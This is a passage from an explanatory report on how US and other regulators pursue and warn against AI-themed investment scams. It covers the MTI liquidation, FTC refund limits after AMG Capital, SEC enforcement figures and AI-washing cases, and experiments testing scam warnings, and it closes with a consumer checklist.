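Most of the rest appears to have gone to lawyers. The tax authority had originally claimed R931 million, including about R580 million in penalties. In a South African High Court case, the applicants blamed the liquidators for this claim, saying the liquidators had failed to file MTI's tax returns.

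Investors had lodged claims of R1.62 billion by April 2024. The December balance would cover about a third of that. If the CFTC's claim of roughly R30 billion ranked equally with theirs, the balance would cover less than 2% of the combined claims.

The CFTC's figure also overstates members' combined losses because it is the total bitcoin they put in, without subtracting what they got back. According to an auditor's report cited by The Citizen, MTI paid 32,285 bitcoin back to investors before it collapsed, leaving a shortfall of 6,908. The 1,280 bitcoin recovered is less than a fifth of even that smaller amount.

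Many members withdrew more than they had paid in, and the liquidators are suing people who made withdrawals to get bitcoin back. The principle is reasonable, because those withdrawals came out of other members' deposits, but the liquidators want repayment at the current price of bitcoin. They asked for R97,000 from one man who had put in R20,000 in July 2020 and withdrawn bitcoin worth R21,000 a few months later, when he became suspicious. On 29 May 2026, the English High Court refused to throw out the liquidators' claims there, according to South Square's *New Judgment* (2026). Peters & Peters' *Strike Out, Prescription and Section 426* explains that the judge left open whether the liquidators had sued too late, because he could not decide that without a trial.

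### FTC refunds after *AMG Capital*

FTC income cases also tend to produce large judgments but smaller payments. The $15.7 million judgment in the FBA Machine case covers almost 99% of the $15.9 million the FTC estimates buyers lost, but the agency agreed to suspend part of it. In a typical suspended judgment, the defendants swear to a list of everything they own and hand over the assets named in the order, and the FTC collects nothing more. If they lied about their finances, the full amount becomes due.

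Buyers can receive refunds only from what the FTC collects, and a receiver's fees may come out of the same assets first. The $15.7 million therefore measures what buyers lost, and reporting it as money they will receive would be a mistake.

The FTC could at least ask for refunds in that case. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act allows it to seek an injunction in federal court, and for decades judges also used that section to order repayment. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about payday loans, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the power to grant injunctions does not include the power to order repayment. The decision overturned an award of $1.27 billion. That July, the House passed a bill to restore the power, but the Senate did not.

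The FTC can still obtain refunds in several ways. Under section 19 of the FTC Act, it generally has three years to seek them in court when a seller breaks certain rules. These include the Business Opportunity Rule, which was part of the case against FBA Machine. The FTC can also use the Telemarketing Sales Rule for many phone sales, and a law on online subscriptions if the seller hid the renewal terms or made cancelling difficult. It can bring a case jointly with a state whose own law allows refunds, or the seller can agree to pay in a settlement.

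If no such rule applies, the FTC must win an order in its own administrative proceedings and then persuade a federal court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

This matters a great deal for Pelloway, whose subscription probably falls outside the Business Opportunity Rule. The FTC could stop the 87% accuracy claim without proving what Pelloway knew. But to get subscribers' money back over that claim alone, it would have to litigate twice and show something close to dishonesty, so a careless seller might be able to keep the money.

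The FTC also uses penalties to pressure companies. In October 2021 it sent more than 1,100 companies a notice describing illegal claims about earnings, which makes it easier to seek penalties from any recipient that later makes such claims. The FTC used the notice against WealthPress, which sold trading recommendations by subscription. In 2023 WealthPress agreed to refund over $1.2 million and pay a $500,000 penalty.

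### Fewer SEC cases

The SEC, whose fiscal year ends on 30 September, has brought fewer cases each year since fiscal 2024. Most of the figures below come from WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All enforcement actions | 583 | 456 | 348 |
| Standalone actions | 431 | 303 | 235 |
| Money ordered | $8.2 billion | $17.9 billion, or $2.7 billion as adjusted | $1.095 billion, or $860 million net of offsets |
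| Money returned to investors | $345 million | $262 million | $731 million |

Standalone actions are the best measure of new work because the total also includes follow-on cases, in which the SEC bans someone a court has already convicted or restrained. The adjusted 2025 figure excludes judgments in a Ponzi scheme case from 2009 and sums that other courts' orders had already covered. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the SEC had not previously separated out those sums, so the 2024 figure is not directly comparable.

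Brattle's *First Half of FY26 SEC Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 92 actions from October 2025 to March 2026, against 312 in the same months a year earlier. The earlier number was unusually high. Insurance Journal's *SEC Enforcement Activity Drops Dramatically as Agency ‘Resets’* (2026) reports that the SEC brought nearly half of its fiscal 2025 cases before the new administration took office in January 2025. A six-week government shutdown also interrupted the agency's work in autumn 2025, but a gap of that length in a 26-week period cannot explain a 70% fall.

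If the SEC brought 92 actions in the first half of fiscal 2026, it must have brought 256 in the second, well above the 144 in the second half of 2025. Some of that recovery came from the 38 false Form ADV cases it filed on one day in August. If each counts as one standalone action, they make up 16% of the year's total. They were worth bringing, but they needed far less work than a case like Rimar.

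According to the SEC (2026), the $731 million returned in 2026 went to more than 250,000 investors, an average of roughly $2,900 each. This is an achievement, but much of the money must have come from cases that earlier leaders brought, since Rimar's investors waited 18 months for a plan and Titan's case took about two years to reach the payment stage. The total is therefore of little use in judging the new approach to choosing cases. The effect of bringing fewer cases now will appear in the payments of 2028 and later.

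### How many were AI cases

None of these totals shows AI cases separately. The table sorts the SEC cases described so far in which the agency said a claim about AI or automated trading was false. It dates each case by when the SEC sued or settled, and counts related defendants as one case.

| Fiscal year | The seller had a working business | Alleged theft, or a fund or platform that did not exist |
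|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Delphia, Global Predictions, Kubient | Sewell, QZ Asset Management |
| 2025 | Rimar, Presto, Nate | 5 Fruits |
| 2026 | None | Morocoin, Fuller, Cryptoaiml, TSAI Pro |

The yearly counts are five, four and four, so these cases did not fall as fast as the SEC's total. The type of case changed much more than the number. Presto was the last company in the table to settle over exaggeration, on 14 January 2025, six days before the change of administration. The SEC sued Nate's founder that April, but it accuses him of faking demonstrations.

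Thirteen cases are too few to measure a trend, and the SEC has brought others. Cases also take years to build. Delphia settled more than two and a half years after examiners learned of its false claims. Even so, the empty cell for 2026 fits the agency's stated priorities.

### New units and fewer staff

In February 2025, the SEC replaced its crypto and cyber team with the Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit. The new unit started with about 30 lawyers and fraud specialists, while the old team had 50 positions. It handles fraud involving AI as well as hacking, crypto fraud and the takeover of brokerage accounts. DLA Piper (2025) concluded from officials' remarks in May 2025 that AI washing was a core enforcement priority.

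In July 2026 the SEC (2026) announced a Retail Fraud Working Group to look for schemes aimed at ordinary investors. The group's task is to generate its own cases, which could shorten the delay before a lawsuit. Troutman's *SEC Forms New Retail Fraud Working Group to Target Investor Fraud* (2026) notes that the group's mandate also covers advisers' and brokers' duties to customers, so it could pursue a licensed firm that exaggerates. Finance Magnates' *SEC Brings Back Its Retail Fraud Squad After Years Dormant* reports that a similar group existed during the first Trump administration.

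The SEC also created a position covering AI and examinations that month. *By creating a new AI and exams position* (Nicodemus, 2026) suggests this may mean more enforcement of the Marketing Rule. That would be welcome, since a routine examination exposed Delphia.

The agency is also turning to AI for its own investigations. WilmerHale, a law firm, describes a new Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics ("super intelligence" is now the federal government's term for AI) and expects it to spot anomalies earlier and review documents faster. This is a forecast and does not show that AI has found any cases yet.

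Software of this kind could be very good at comparing thousands of filings, but people would still need to check the results. Suppose that 40 of 20,000 filings are false, and the software catches 90% of the false ones and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. It would flag 36 false filings and about 400 honest ones, so only about one flag in 12 would be correct. Staff could settle many of these cases by phoning the supposed office.

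The SEC has fewer people to do this. Its chair, Paul Atkins, said the agency had about 4,200 employees in May 2025, down from about 5,000 a year earlier, according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Year-End Update* (2026). Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division* reports that the agency has lost hundreds of enforcement staff over two years.

Other agencies also shrank. The CFTC had only about 700 employees and lost around a fifth of them in fiscal 2025. It also merged its specialist enforcement teams into two, one for complex fraud and one for retail fraud and general enforcement. The FTC had about 1,300 employees at the start of 2025, and its chair, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress that May that he was aiming for about 1,100. The deepest planned cuts were at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose leaders tried in April 2025 to dismiss about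 1,500 of its 1,700 staff and faced a long court fight.

### Whether real firms can now exaggerate without punishment

In its results for fiscal 2025, the SEC (2026) defends its lower numbers by criticizing its previous leadership's priorities. That leadership brought 95 actions, with $2.3 billion in penalties, against firms that had failed to keep records of staff messages. The SEC says those cases identified no direct harm to investors. It also argues that fraud cases often take two years or more to produce results, so an agency that moves its lawyers to fraud cases will look less active for a while.

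The size of the frauds supports this argument. *SEC and state regulators tighten grip on fraud in fiscal 2026* (Randall, 2026) describes a case against Goliath Ventures, which allegedly raised at least $425 million from over 1,300 investors. An SEC lawyer who could stop a scheme like that a few months earlier would save people far more than the $400,000 that Delphia and Global Predictions together paid in penalties.

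Critics such as Hodgkins, in *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale*, reply that the SEC has for decades also enforced rules meant to prevent harm. The Marketing Rule is one of these, and its requirement to support factual claims will have little force if the SEC sues only after large losses. Enforcement against public companies has also fallen. InvestmentNews' *SEC corporate enforcement hits multi-decade low as agency refocuses on fraud* (2026) reports that the SEC began only five actions against public companies and their subsidiaries in the first half of fiscal 2026, the fewest in any first half for at least 16 years.

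The SEC's criticism of record-keeping cases does not really apply to AI washing. Delphia misled clients about the service they were buying. But their losses were hard to calculate, so a similar case would probably rank low under the SEC's current priorities.

Firms that exaggerate still run some risk. WilmerHale notes that the SEC continues to bring cases over compliance rules, and EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) reports that the SEC is reviewing what AI companies tell investors. Patterson Belknap's *SEC Enforcement Results for FY 2025* notes that the SEC generally has at least five years to sue. If Pelloway were a registered adviser and made a false claim in 2026, the SEC could still sue over it in 2031, under leaders with different priorities.

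State regulators may fill part of the gap. According to Randall, they brought 1,036 actions in 2025 and obtained over $437 million in restitution. Their cases involving investment advisers rose by 30%. But these totals don't separate out cases about AI claims either, and a state agency may have nobody who can trace a trade back through a firm's code.

On balance, the critics seem right about AI claims. A case against a real firm takes relatively little work, because the firm has an address, keeps records and responds to inquiries. Such a case also changes what the firm tells its customers, which a judgment against an anonymous platform cannot do. The SEC could bring a few of these cases each year without taking many people away from Ponzi schemes. Examinations alone would take even less work, but they do not always stop false claims. Delphia kept making them for almost two years after promising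 the SEC that it would correct its marketing.

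## Warning the public

Regulators can also try to warn people before they pay. On 25 January 2024 the CFTC published a customer advisory called "AI Won't Turn Trading Bots into Money Machines", according to Orrick's *Securities regulators issue guidance and an RFC on AI trading scams* (2024). The same day, the SEC's investor education office issued a joint alert with FINRA and the North American Securities Administrators Association, which represents state and provincial regulators.

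FINRA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Investment Fraud* gives the text of the alert, and Sidley's *U.S. CFTC Seeks Public Input on Use of Artificial Intelligence* summarises the advisory. The table combines the main warning signs and checks from both.

| Warning sign | Advice | Source |
|---|---|---|
| An unregistered platform or seller | Search on Investor.gov, or ask the state regulator | Joint alert |
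| High guaranteed returns, such as an AI system that "can't lose" | Be wary, even if the firm is registered | Joint alert |
| Huge advertised returns | Learn the risks of the underlying assets, and subtract fees, spreads and subscriptions | CFTC |
| Unfamiliar people running the firm | Research their background, and run a reverse image search on their photos | CFTC |
| An unfamiliar trading website | Look up the age of its domain name | CFTC |
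| Promotion by influencers or strangers met online | Ask an adviser, friend or relative for a second opinion | CFTC |
| A company that seems keener to attract investors than to build its business | Read its SEC filings and compare it with competitors | Joint alert |
| An urgent request from a relative or official, who may be a deepfake | Contact them independently, and agree a family password | Joint alert |

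Very little of this advice depends on how well the AI works. It therefore fits the CFTC's main example, Mirror Trading International, whose members lost money although little trading took place.

Later warnings mostly describe new ways of disguising scams. In November 2025 the Central Bank of Ireland (2025) warned about fake comparison websites, which collect the details of people who are shopping for a financial product and so expect a call. It also warned about recovery schemes, which target people who have already lost money. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investor Scams* (2024) describes an American example of a recovery scheme. In 2023 the Justice Department charged two men over a $25 million crypto scheme with a supposed AI trading bot. The men had allegedly also asked their victims to pay a fictitious "Federal Crypto Reserve" to get their money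 back.

In March 2026 the Ontario Securities Commission (OSC) warned about platforms that display licence numbers from invented regulators or use the OSC's branding, according to Mondo Visione's *Ontario Securities Commission Warns Investors About Rising Fake Registration Schemes* (2026). In BPFI's *Surge in AI-generated online adverts promoting bogus state-backed investment schemes* (2026), Irish banks reported AI-generated advertisements for such schemes and noted that many victims of investment scams are in their early 50s and planning for retirement. In 2026, Australia's ASIC announced more action against AI-powered investment scams, and Britain's FCA used a character called Emil the Seal to warn commuters at Waterloo station, according to press releases that the OECD cites.

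Besides issuing warnings, Canadian regulators removed 3,961 fraudulent websites between 5 June and 23 November 2025, according to the Canadian Securities Administrators' *Digital Enforcement*. The removals protect people who would never have read a warning, although the operators can open new sites.

### Whether AI can predict markets

The CFTC's advisory states that "AI technology can't predict the future or sudden market changes". Readers could interpret this in several ways, and the evidence for these interpretations differs a lot.

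No trading system can guarantee a profit, because prices depend on future events and even a good system has bad runs. A model that predicts the market's direction correctly 55% of the time, with each day independent of the others, still has about a one in four chance of being wrong more often than right over 20 days. A bank can guarantee interest on a deposit because it owes the money whatever markets do. Somebody who guarantees a trading profit is making a similar promise, so the buyer should ask who would pay if the trades lost money.

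A trading signal also tends to lose its advantage once many people use it, as McLean and Pontiff's study of published share patterns suggests. That evidence is good but indirect, because the patterns did not vanish and were not sold as bots. A bot should lose more of its advantage if its thousands of subscribers all buy the same small crypto token at once.

AI may have some predictive value. The news-based portfolio in *DatedGPT*, for example, made money in a backtest even though the model had no access to later text. Live tests have not shown that AI agents reliably beat the market, but those results cover only the agents tested so far, and the models are improving quickly.

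A warning about what AI can't do may go out of date. Someone who watches an AI model do difficult work every day may decide the CFTC's view of AI is outdated and ignore the rest of its advice. "No trading system can guarantee a profit, however good its AI" would be safer wording, and would have warned people about Mirror Trading International just as well.

### The Ontario experiments

The Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* describes an experiment on whether AI makes investment scams more persuasive and whether warnings help. The OSC and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, gave 2,010 Canadian adults $10,000 of pretend money to divide among six social media posts, three genuine and three fraudulent. Participants had to invest all of it, and their pay depended partly on the results. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups.

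| Group | People | Average amount put into the frauds |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional scams | 480 | $4,361 |
| AI-enhanced scams | 530 | $5,328 |
| AI-enhanced scams, after a post explaining the signs of a scam | 511 | $4,771 |
| AI-enhanced scams, with a simulated browser plug-in that labelled suspicious posts | 489 | $3,682 |

The AI-enhanced scams attracted 22% more money than the conventional ones, but that figure combines the effects of several changes, so it does not show how persuasive a claim to use AI is. Only one of the three posts advertised an AI trading algorithm. The researchers used AI to polish the wording of another and to make a video for the third, while the conventional versions contained grammar mistakes.

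An earlier experiment by the Ontario Securities Commission (OSC) suggests that the AI claim may not have been the main attraction. *OSC study examines role of artificial intelligence in retail investing* reports that participants received a suggestion for investing a hypothetical $20,000 from a human adviser, an AI tool, or a human using an AI tool. They followed the AI's advice about as closely as the human's. The task was different, though, and did not involve scams.

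The post about scam signs reduced the money going into frauds by 10%, and the plug-in reduced it by 31%. The researchers call the post an "inoculation" because it shows people a weakened example of the trick before they meet the real one. Both results are worthwhile, but people with the plug-in still put $3,682 into the frauds, even though it had labelled every one. Someone who split the money equally without reading anything would have put in $5,000. A real plug-in would miss some frauds, and the Behavioural Insights Team cites research showing that people trust unlabelled posts more when other posts carry labels.

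The plug-in also put a yellow "medium risk" label on one of the genuine posts. The published averages imply that this post received about $1,057, compared with about $2,631 for each of the other two genuine posts and $1,227 for each fraud. People seem to have treated the labeled post much like a scam, though it may have been the least popular of the three genuine posts even without the label.

### Lessons, games and payment alerts

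Lessons about fraud wear off unless they are repeated. In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) ran a trial with 1,976 US adults. Some watched a three-minute video or read a text about fraudsters' techniques, such as promising enormous returns or claiming that many people have already joined. The others got no lesson. Participants then rated how likely they were to invest, on a scale from 1 to 10.

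| Average rating | No lesson | Video | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent offers | 5.41 | 3.21 | 3.03 |
| Genuine offer | 5.14 | 4.80 | 4.51 |

Six months later, people who had received only the original lesson were no better at spotting frauds than people who had received none. A reminder after three months preserved some of the benefit, and by then the lessons no longer reduced interest in genuine offers. The text alone may even have harmed people with less financial knowledge. After six months, those who had read it thought losses from the frauds were less likely than similar people who had read nothing did. This is worrying because official warnings are mostly text.

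Practice at spotting scams may work better than advice. *ShieldUp!* (Roy, G and Mukherjee, 2025) tested a 15-minute mobile game with 3,000 people in India. Players got better at recognising scams than people who watched awareness videos and read safety tips, and the improvement was still there after 21 days. Both groups at first distrusted some genuine offers, such as cashback, but this had worn off by day 21.

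A single warning during a scam may do little. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) reports no significant difference in suspicion between 30 people who received one warning about a phone scam and 30 who received none. But a test this small could reliably detect only a large effect.

Changing the payment screen has produced much larger effects. In *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023), nearly 9,000 UK adults completed three payment tasks in a mock banking app, one of them fraudulent. With the ordinary app, 22% made the fraudulent payment. Added text, such as a reminder of how much the customer could lose, cut that share by about a fifth, but it had no significant effect when the fraudulent task came last, perhaps because people had grown used to the text. The best version warned mainly about risky payments and had prominent buttons for cancelling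 or postponing a payment, and only 4% of its users made the fraudulent payment.

That version also reduced the share of genuine payments that participants made from 57% to 50%. This reduction is reasonable when a third of payments are fraudulent, as in the experiment. But if only 10 of 10,000 payments were fraudulent, the same percentages would stop about two frauds and 700 genuine payments. Akesson and colleagues think they overestimated the loss of genuine payments because they had told participants to expect fraud, and a real customer can make a cancelled payment later. Even so, banks have good reason to reserve such screens for payments that look suspicious.

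The frauds in that experiment involved a kitchen invoice, a laptop and a tax bill. A member of a WhatsApp investment club who has trusted its "professor" for weeks might dismiss the same warning screen.

Figures from real banks are harder to interpret. The Paypers' *NAB adopts scam warnings and drives USD 48 mln in abandoned payments* reports that customers of NAB, an Australian bank, abandoned $48.5 million of payments after alerts in November and December 2024. Some of that money was probably going to honest sellers, so the total does not measure fraud prevented. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) concludes that stronger fraud controls in Britain seem to have made some payments more difficult, but finds limited evidence of wider harm.

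A warning can help people who have already started paying. Between 2013 and 2017, Western Australia's government wrote to people whose transfers suggested they were being scammed. According to the Behavioural Insights Team, 73% of recipients stopped sending money to the places concerned and another 13% sent less. Some might have stopped anyway, but the letters did reach the people at greatest risk.

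### How warnings can fail

When regulators tell people to look up a seller, they give fraudsters a reason to file documents for people to find, as the false Forms D and ADV show. The invented regulators in the OSC's warning are worse, because a victim who checks a licence number with one is checking it with the fraudster. The checks the CFTC recommends have similar gaps. A fraudster can buy an old domain name, and a reverse image search will find no earlier copy of a face that an AI model has just generated.

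A failed registration check is therefore much stronger evidence than a passed one. People should avoid a US firm that isn't registered when it should be, but a listing on the SEC's website may show only that someone filed a form.

Broad warnings may also turn people away from honest automated advice, though the evidence is mixed. The yellow label seems to have hurt a genuine post in Ontario, while the loss of interest in genuine offers was small in the US trial and temporary in both the US and India. *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud* (Byrne, Putman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in Nigeria in which timely lessons about fraud even increased small businesses' trust in digital finance. Regulators most need to know how a warning about AI affects interest in a legitimate robo-adviser, and none of these experiments shows that.

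People who avoid every automated service might leave their savings in cash or pay more for a human adviser. Warnings would probably do less harm if they focused on what fraudsters ask people to do, such as wiring money to a stranger, rather than treating the word "AI" as a danger sign.

### A ten-minute check

The Ontario Securities Commission's *Investor warnings and alerts* advises people to check a seller's registration before sending any money. The steps below add some checks suggested by the cases, and a seller who says there is no time for these checks should be considered to have failed them.

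1. Find out who will hold the money (one minute). Stop if the seller wants cash handed to a courier, crypto sent to a wallet address, or a wire to an account in somebody else's name.
2. Work out the promised return over a year (two minutes). YieldTrust.ai told new investors to expect up to 2.2% a day, which would turn $1,000 into about $2.8 million. Stop if the seller guarantees a trading profit.
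3. Look up the firm in the official register (three minutes). Type the regulator's address instead of following a link. In the United States, Investor.gov has a search tool. Make sure that the entry shows a current registration, because a Form D or a report from an exempt adviser is not one.
4. Call the firm and ask whether the offer is theirs (three minutes). Use the number in the register, or find a well-known firm's own website independently.
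5. Search for the seller's name with the word "warning" (one minute).

Morocoin's customers could have stopped when the platform asked them to wire money to strangers. Nathan Fuller's investors could have done the same when he allegedly guaranteed their profits.

The check does not show whether a real firm is exaggerating. Delphia would probably have passed all five steps while it was making its false claims. The check also does not detect a genuine bot that loses money, an advertised return taken from one lucky account, or a new fraud that nobody has reported. A careful fraudster could also pass the check by stealing a registered adviser's name and staffing a convincing phone line. Someone whose chosen product passes should still ask what all its customers, including those who left, earned after fees.
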